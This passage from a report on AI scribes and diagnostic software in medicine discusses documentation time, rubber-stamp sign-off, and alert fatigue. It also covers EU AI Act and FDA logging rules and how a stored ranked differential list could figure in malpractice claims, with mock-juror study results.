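| Five institutions (Mass General Brigham) | No | 16 minutes |
| *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* | No | About 24 minutes for 20 patients |

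Reading a 209-word list for every patient would use up most or all of the time a scribe saves, even before any corrections. A hospital that introduced a scribe and mandatory sign-off together could leave its doctors with no more time than they had before.

Simulations and self-reports suggest much bigger savings, but a hospital should not plan around them. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe cut documentation time in simulated consultations by 69.1%, but the consultations were not significantly shorter. Most physicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* said they saved hours a week outside clinic, but data from the record system showed that the heaviest users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes. Olsen, Harbig and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice*,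 asked 20 doctors to estimate their documentation time. The estimates fell by about half a category on a five-step scale, but the study had no control group and did not measure how much the doctors edited the drafts.

Pooled studies still leave the size of the effect on documentation time uncertain. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports a fall of 0.24 standard deviations, with a range from a fall of 1.10 to a rise of 0.61. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a pooled estimate three times as large, a fall of 0.72 (0.45 to 0.99).

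Time is also an incomplete measure of the burden. DAX users saved no clear amount of time, but their ratings of the work's demands fell by 40 points on a 400-point scale compared with the control group. Consultant360 reports that the Wisconsin investigators concluded the scribe reduced exhaustion but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment. Doctors often say that a scribe lets them listen without typing at the same time. If divided attention tires them, a list that interrupts a consultation could be a greater burden than the 52 seconds it takes to read would suggest.

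### Work that moves to checking

Xiao, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies, 30 of them about AI scribes, in *Evidence on artificial intelligence-assisted clinical documentation and healthcare workers’ emotional wellbeing*. They classed 23 as mostly favourable and 12 as mixed. Clinicians typed less and had less to remember, but some had to look for omissions, correct errors, restore their own style and decide when not to use the tool. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is why the documentation burden often fell while results for burnout varied.

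The review does not estimate how many minutes clinicians shifted from writing to checking. Only four of the 35 studies had few methodological problems, and several had ties to the companies that sold the tools. The review also excluded systems used only for diagnosis. Its findings therefore give reason to expect that clinicians would have to check a diagnostic log, but they do not show how much work that would take.

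The German eye clinic comes closer to mandatory sign-off, because a senior physician had to approve every junior doctor's discharge letters. Eleven of the 27 junior doctors chose to keep using an AI system that drew on the patient's record to suggest the next words of the letter's conclusion. Heilmeyer and colleagues counted how many rounds of senior review each letter needed, with one as the minimum.

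| Junior doctors | Review rounds before | Review rounds after | Words per minute before | Words per minute after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 1.36 | 1.26 | 39.5 | 46.7 |
| Non-users | 1.27 | 1.23 | 41.8 | 44.4 |

The number of rounds fell more among AI users, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The AI users also started with more rounds, so they had more room to improve. The study therefore doesn't show that AI reduced the seniors' work, though it also gives no sign of a large increase.

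The number of review rounds also doesn't measure how long the senior physician spent on each letter or how carefully they read it, so fewer returned letters could mean that the letters were better or that the physician signed them more quickly. The gain in writing speed was statistically significant, but words per minute favors this tool because it includes words that the AI suggested and does not count a shorter letter as an improvement.

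### Longer notes and unread signatures

AI can save the writer time but give later readers more to read. *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* summarises a study of more than 198,000 emergency visits. AI scribes saved physicians about 1.6 minutes per note and human scribes about 3.3, but the AI scribes produced longer notes. In the Melbourne study, doctors edited 248 AI notes, and the median edit added 50 words and deleted none.

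The deletions may be missing because the drafts contained little that was wrong, or because the doctors added what they remembered without reading the rest closely. The investigators also collected transcripts of the consultations, and comparing them with the final notes could show which explanation is right. A diagnostic log allows the same kind of check if it keeps both the original list and the version the doctor signed.

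If software pasted a 209-word differential into every chart note, it would add about 4,200 words a day for 20 patients. Each later reader would spend another 52 seconds on every note, and doctors who fear a lawsuit might add more text. It is better to keep the full list in the log and link to it from the chart note.

Too many flags cause a similar problem. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* cites one study in which sepsis alerts increased clinicians' workload and another in which image-reading software did, though it rates this evidence as very uncertain. In the example week above, six of the ten flags were false alarms. If serious mistakes occurred in only one list in 100, at least nine of the ten would be false alarms, and a doctor who had dismissed that many in a row would have little reason to read the next one carefully.

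The share of flags that doctors ignore depends on how often the flags are right, so each hospital needs its own figure, which it can get by comparing the diagnostic log with the record system's audit log. If doctors ignore a high share of flags, the reason may be poor flags rather than carelessness.

Sign-off can turn into a habit in the same way. A doctor reads the first lists closely and finds most of them acceptable. Signing faster has no visible consequence, and the next patient is waiting. After a few weeks, the signature may show only that the doctor clicked a button. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", so most checks find nothing even though the errors are frequent enough to matter.

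Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, analysed 952 posts and comments from clinicians' forums on Reddit. They conclude that time pressure and each clinician's checking habits influence whether clinicians catch an AI scribe's errors or carry them forward. Forum users are anonymous and often write about unusually good or bad experiences, so the posts can't show how many doctors sign notes without reading them.

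A hospital can use its own log to check whether doctors read the lists before signing them, by comparing the time each list appeared with the time the doctor signed it. A doctor who signs a 209-word list after four seconds has not read it all. A long interval is weaker evidence that the doctor did read it, because the doctor may have been on the telephone. If the median interval is only a few seconds, the hospital should stop asking for the signature or ask for it in fewer cases. A signature on an unread list is worse than none, since a review panel could mistake it for the doctor's agreement with the list.

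### Whether writing the reasons helps doctors think

Time spent writing can be useful, because a doctor has to look for the evidence against a diagnosis before writing it down. A doctor who had settled on muscle strain for the woman with chest pain would have to explain her fast heart rate.

In structured reflection, the doctor lists the findings that support each possible diagnosis and those that count against it, including expected findings that are absent. The doctor then names the most likely diagnosis and the next steps. All 50 physicians in the trial that gave some of them access to GPT-4 filled in a grid of this kind, which the investigators had adapted from methods that improved diagnosis in earlier studies. The investigators warned that efforts to reduce diagnostic error have had limited effects overall, and that even the best methods are hard to fit into everyday practice.

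Because both groups used the grid, the trial can't show whether filling it in improved accuracy. The median time per case, including reading, was 565 seconds without GPT-4 and 519 seconds with it. At about nine minutes each, 20 patients would take three hours. But these cases were difficult, and few doctors would need a grid for a simple problem such as a sprained ankle.

GPT-4 did not clearly make the work faster or better. After adjustment, physicians who had it were 82 seconds faster per case, but the plausible range was from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower. Those who already used ChatGPT at least occasionally saved more than two minutes. The effect on scores was similar for residents and more senior physicians, with no clear benefit for either group.

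Any benefit doctors get from writing the list may disappear when the AI writes it, because they only have to recognise contrary evidence on the screen instead of searching for it. The radiologists who saw a ranked list with short reasons still followed a wrong first entry more often than not. They would probably have rejected it more often if reading reasons had the same effect as writing them.

The trial by Everett and colleagues offers some contrary evidence, because doctors scored about as well whether they read the AI's analysis first or wrote their own answers first. But the AI supplied some of the reasons that earned marks, so the score partly measures the AI's work. The trial also didn't test whether doctors could still do the task alone after months of reading AI lists.

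A direct test would give doctors the same cases and randomly assign them to write their own reasons, read the AI's, or do neither. Some of the AI's lists of hypotheses would need to be wrong, and all the doctors would later diagnose new cases without help.

Until someone runs that test, a hospital can keep a small part of the writing. Before the AI's list appears, the doctor could add to their first view one reason their leading diagnosis might be wrong. A fifteen-word reason would take about 22 seconds to write at the speed of the German junior doctors, or seven and a half minutes for 20 patients. If the hospital asked for this only with complaints such as chest pain, a doctor who saw two such patients a day would spend 45 seconds a day on it.

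## Legal duties to keep the log, and its use in malpractice claims

A doctor who writes down why their leading diagnosis might be wrong creates evidence that a patient's lawyer could later use, and so does software that stores a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Hospitals can mostly still choose whether to keep such records. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main US rules on decision support and health records require such a list or a record of missing information, though parts of them come close to doing so.

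### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, which is likely to cover much diagnostic software. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works after sale.

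Article 12 does not list what a diagnostic system must record. Its only detailed list applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, and includes the times of each use and the people who checked the result. *Record-Keeping*, a draft guide from the company BAUER GROUP, presents similar items as the minimum for every high-risk system. A hospital that followed the guide could record who checked a diagnosis without keeping the system's ranked list of possible diagnoses.

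*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, times and model versions is not enough to comply with Article 12, because many serious failures come from how people and AI divide and check the work. On that reading, a diagnostic log would need to show what the doctor saw and did as well as what the model produced. Article 12 doesn't apply yet, so no court has tested the argument.

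Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay alert to automation bias, which the article names. A ranked list of hypotheses that also notes missing information would help with all of this, but a developer could also try to comply by providing a single diagnosis with a clear explanation.

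Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires "deployers", such as hospitals, to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to trained people, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Developers have the same six-month minimum under Article 19, unless another law sets a different period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Patients usually have much longer to sue. In Germany, for example, they generally have three years from the end of the year in which they learned of the grounds for a claim, so a hospital that keeps logs for only six months could delete the relevant one long before a patient sues.

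The EU postponed these duties in an amendment that, according to Cooley, took effect on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, according to National Law Review. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III, which include software that triages emergency patients.

The amendment could also reduce the duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new clause requiring the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where a product's own safety law already gives equal or better protection. For those products, the Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include logging, human oversight and the developer's duty to keep logs. Article 26 is outside that range, so a hospital could still have to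 keep its logs even if the Commission had relaxed the requirement for the product to generate them.

### US rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the agency's current explanation, issued on 29 January 2026. To stay outside device regulation, the software must:

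- not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of an electrocardiogram;
- display or analyse medical information, such as symptoms, test results or a radiologist's written report;
- support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgment;
- let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

One FDA example is software that gives a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software even if it shows a single diagnosis, as long as the alternatives are highly improbable and a professional reviews and finalises the output. A vendor can therefore avoid device regulation without showing a ranked list.

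The independent-review test comes closest to requiring a list of gaps. National Law Review reports that the software should give the clinician relevant facts about the patient and other "unknowns". For the woman with chest pain, the blood test that nobody had done would be one such unknown. Frier Levitt, a law firm, adds that the software or its labelling should state the inputs it needs and explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. Another National Law Review analysis says the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. In an emergency, software with a list that takes 52 seconds to read might not pass the test.

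The independent-review test applies to the display and does not require a hospital to store anything. It is also part of a guidance document, which is not binding by itself. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) adds that the agency's other digital health policies still apply to software that counts as a device.

Most US hospitals use federally certified health record systems. The certification rules require an audit trail of who viewed or changed a patient's record. Since January 2025 they have also required a certified system to describe any predictive model that its developer supplies, including the model's purpose, training data and test results. For older alerts based on fixed rules, the system must let users export their feedback with the action they took, the date and the place. This export resembles a small part of a diagnostic log, but the requirement doesn't cover predictive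 models. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping the requirement for model descriptions, so a hospital should check which version of the rules is in force.

| Rule | Date | Log or display | Closest it comes to a ranking or a list of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Log | Events that help to identify risks |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Same | Display | Output that a person can interpret and override |
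| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Same | Log | None, but they set a minimum time for keeping logs |
| FDA guidance | January 2026, not binding | Display | Relevant unknowns about the patient |
| US certification rules | January 2025, under revision | Both | Feedback on rule-based alerts |

### How a log enters a claim

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in both the United States and Germany, a patient who claims malpractice must prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. A log is mainly evidence about breach, because it shows what information the doctor had. It can also be evidence about causation, because its timestamps show whether an earlier diagnosis would have left enough time for treatment.

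The patient's lawyer would normally start with the medical record, where the chart note might mention the AI. Once the lawsuit begins, the lawyer can demand other relevant documents through a process called discovery in the US. Courts have already ordered hospitals to hand over audit trails of ordinary health records, as a New York appeals court did in *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), and an AI log is an obvious next request. A hospital that expects a lawsuit has to stop deleting relevant records, or a court may penalise it.

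Expert witnesses would then explain the log to the court, and either side could ask for a re-run test. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, so a log may affect negotiations more often than verdicts. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions already store the AI's findings permanently with the images.

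### Fourth on the list at 6%

Suppose a 54-year-old man with diabetes comes to an emergency department after three days of severe back pain. At 15:20 the software shows the doctor this list, which is invented like the rest of the case:

| Rank | Diagnosis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muscle strain | 0.58 |
| 2 | Slipped disc | 0.20 |
| 3 | Kidney infection | 0.11 |
| 4 | Spinal epidural abscess | 0.06 |
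| | Other | 0.05 |

A spinal epidural abscess is a pocket of pus that can press on the spinal cord. Below the list, the screen shows one piece of missing information: "Blood test for inflammation not done; could raise abscess." The doctor finds normal strength in the man's legs, diagnoses a strain and sends him home. Two days later he can't move his legs, and an MRI shows the abscess.

The man's lawyer would argue that the doctor had the right diagnosis on the screen, along with a cheap test that could have led to it, and wrote nothing about either. The lawyer would add that 6% is a high risk for a disease that can paralyse. If missing the abscess has a harm weight of 100 and an MRI scan has a weight of 2, sending the man home without a scan has an expected harm of 6, three times that of the scan. If the hospital had stored its own danger weights in the log, the lawyer could use those instead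 of inventing them.

The defence would point out that the software gave an abscess only a 6% chance and ranked the same cause first as the doctor did. If the 6% is well calibrated, scanning every such patient would mean about 16 scans without an abscess for each one that found it. The figure may mean very little if nobody has checked the calibration. The doctor also examined the man's legs. The legal standard is what a competent doctor would have done, and the software's output doesn't determine that.

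The defence has a good answer on the scan but a weaker one on the blood test, which was quick, cheap and named on the screen. A short chart note from 15:30, such as "abscess considered, no fever, normal leg strength", would have helped the doctor more than an explanation given three years later. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, an opinion piece on the insurers' view, advises clinicians to record why they agreed or disagreed with the software. Doing this for every entry would add a lot of paperwork, so it makes sense only for dangerous diagnoses that the doctor decides not to investigate.

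If the display had shown only three diagnoses, the log would still contain the abscess at 0.06, but the doctor would never have seen it. The man's lawyer would then have more reason to pursue whoever set that limit, which could be the hospital or the vendor.

### The effect of hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. A ranked list could make this hindsight bias worse. Everyone in court knows that the man had an abscess, so they will look straight at the fourth line. If the 6% estimate was accurate, six of every 100 patients with the same list would have an abscess. The other 94 would have no reason to sue over the abscess entry, so the jury sees only a case in which the warning came true.

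The log can also protect the doctor from hindsight. Without it, an expert for the patient could testify that any competent doctor would have suspected an abscess. The log shows that software with the same information ranked three other conditions as more likely. To use the log fairly, the lawyers could give an independent expert the version from 15:20, mixed with logs from patients who recovered. They would ask what the expert would have done in each case before revealing any outcomes.

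### Experiments with mock jurors

Experts told Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, that there are few precedents for how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology. Researchers have studied the question by asking members of the public to judge invented cases. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published two such experiments in *NEJM AI* in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people judged a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan, and 682 judged one in which a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

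| What the participants learned | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, a correct AI flag raised the share of people siding with the patient by 16.6 percentage points compared with no AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share fell by 6.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A stored AI output may therefore hurt a doctor who disagreed with it more than it helps one who agreed.

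Telling participants the AI's error rate removed the penalty in the brain-bleed case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein's explanation that people often assume AI "gets everything perfect". The low error rate for negative results also helped the radiologist, perhaps because a bleed that such a reliable system missed must have been hard to see. In the lung-cancer case, the error rates changed the result by only 5.6 and 7.1 points, which could be due to chance with about 136 people per version. Bettelheim's article of 23 November 2026 gives the same 72.9% and 78.7%, so those figures are not from a newer experiment.

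The team's newer study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, used the brain-bleed case again with 282 people. In every version, the AI flagged the scan as abnormal and the radiologist concluded that there was no bleed. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the flag. Penn State reports that the figure was 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after the flag. That is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, though the comparison is rough because the experiments were separate.

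This gives doctors a legal reason to have the software record their first view before the AI's list appears, since the record could show that they assessed the case independently. The protection may be narrow, because AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading helps when the AI also misses the abnormality. The radiologist in the study also never changed their mind. If a patient had an abscess, a doctor who first wrote "abscess" and then dropped it after seeing "muscle strain" at the top of the list would have left a record of abandoning the correct diagnosis.

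These experiments tested flags on images, not ranked differentials. A flag means that something on the image looks wrong, while a list with an abscess in fourth place suggests that the cause is probably something else. In the back-pain case, the man's lawyer would liken the list to an AI that found the disease, and the defence would liken it to an AI that missed the disease. Results for those two versions of the brain-bleed case differed by 23 points, so the verdict could depend on which comparison the jurors accept. Researchers could test this by varying only the disease's rank and probability.

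The equivalent of an error rate for a ranked list is the system's calibration. A hospital can check this only if it has kept the lists for patients who turned out to be fine. That larger set of logs would help a doctor in court, even if the log for their own patient looked bad.

Other experiments have tested AI treatment advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study using the case of a woman given chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, and added German adults and German physicians. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

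| Participants | Doctor accepted standard treatment from the AI | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 |

When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, participants gave accepting and rejecting it equivalent ratings for reasonableness. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants still considered the rejections fairly reasonable. The physicians' ratings are useful because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. If the same pattern holds for diagnosis, ignoring the AI carries the most legal risk when it suggests something good doctors would do anyway, such as a routine blood test.

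Bernstein warns that doctors may respond with defensive medicine, ordering scans and tests mainly to protect themselves. A ranked list could encourage this more than a flag does. If each list names five diseases and the doctor accepts one, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would have 80 rejected suggestions on record daily.

### Who should be liable

According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 calling for laws to shield physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation. The AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable if a defective product harms a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that it also wants protection for doctors who used a product as intended, compulsory insurance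 for AI companies, and liability for hospitals and insurers that require the use of a particular product. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an AMA issue brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities.

One of the AMA's concerns is that an AI could make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor would have no way to check it. Showing the doctor what information is missing would address this concern, but it would also make the doctor more responsible for acting on it.

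In the UK, Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that protects healthcare professionals, argues that clinicians risk a negligence claim if they reject good AI advice or follow bad AI advice. It warns that they could become a "liability sink", the easiest target for a claim about a system that they barely control. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, explains that patients in England and Wales probably can't use the 1987 product liability law against stand-alone software, because courts have held that software isn't a "product". The EU has changed its law to cover software, and member states must apply the new rules from 9 December 2026. A court can then presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, so vendors in the EU have a strong reason to keep their logs.

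One argument against shielding clinicians from liability is that patients usually have no say in whether their doctor uses AI. Phillips points out that the vendor may be in another country or insolvent. She also argues that ordinary negligence law is flexible enough to divide the blame between, for example, a hospital that never tested the tool and a manufacturer that exaggerated its accuracy. But courts have decided so few cases that nobody yet knows what standard applies.

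In the back-pain case, a shield might also leave the man with nobody to sue. The software listed the abscess and the missing blood test, so it would be hard to prove it defective, and the shield would protect the doctor who declined the suggestion. Legislators could limit the protection to doctors who had a sensible medical reason for declining it, but the result would be close to existing negligence law.

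Vendors can also avoid liability. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama wrongful-death case over a heart-screening tool, the developer wasn't liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The argument for making vendors and hospitals share liability is therefore stronger than the argument for exempting doctors. Sharing liability fairly requires a record of what each party controlled, including what data the model received, what part of its output the hospital chose to display, and what the doctor did next.

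### Patients' access and protected reviews

Patients may be able to read the log without filing a lawsuit. US privacy law gives them a right to the records that a provider uses to make decisions about them. A ranked list on the doctor's screen fits that description well, but it's less clear whether a reasoning trace that no clinician opened does. The right doesn't cover material that the hospital prepares for a lawsuit.

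EU data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. An entry such as "abscess, 0.06" is personal data if the hospital can link it to a patient, even if the log uses a pseudonym. The hospital may have to remove some details, such as a colleague's private comment, to protect other people.

*The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) also lists a right to an explanation among the EU rules that apply to diagnostic AI. The right in the AI Act is narrower than this suggests, because Article 86 limits it to the high-risk uses in Annex III. It could help a patient assessed by emergency triage software, but not one diagnosed by software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. It also entitles the patient to an explanation of the AI's role in the decision, but not to the log.

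Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can keep some internal analyses of errors out of court if they prepare them for an outside patient safety organisation. The protection doesn't cover the original patient record or other information that exists separately from the safety review. It probably doesn't cover a log that software wrote during care either, and sending the organisation a copy would not protect the original. The man's lawyer could therefore probably obtain the list from 15:20, but might not obtain a review panel's later finding that the software had given too little weight to his diabetes.

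State laws differ. Florida's constitution gives patients access to records of adverse medical incidents, and the state's supreme court held in 2017 that the federal Act did not override this right. A legal duty to keep logs would make them harder to protect from disclosure, because the federal protection generally doesn't cover records that a hospital keeps to meet another legal requirement.

A hospital should therefore store the original log separately from the panel's re-run tests and discussions, and assume that a court may see the log. It should also tell clinicians that a court may see what they write in the feedback field. A quick comment such as "it always lists abscess, I ignore that" could do the doctor more harm in court than the 6%.
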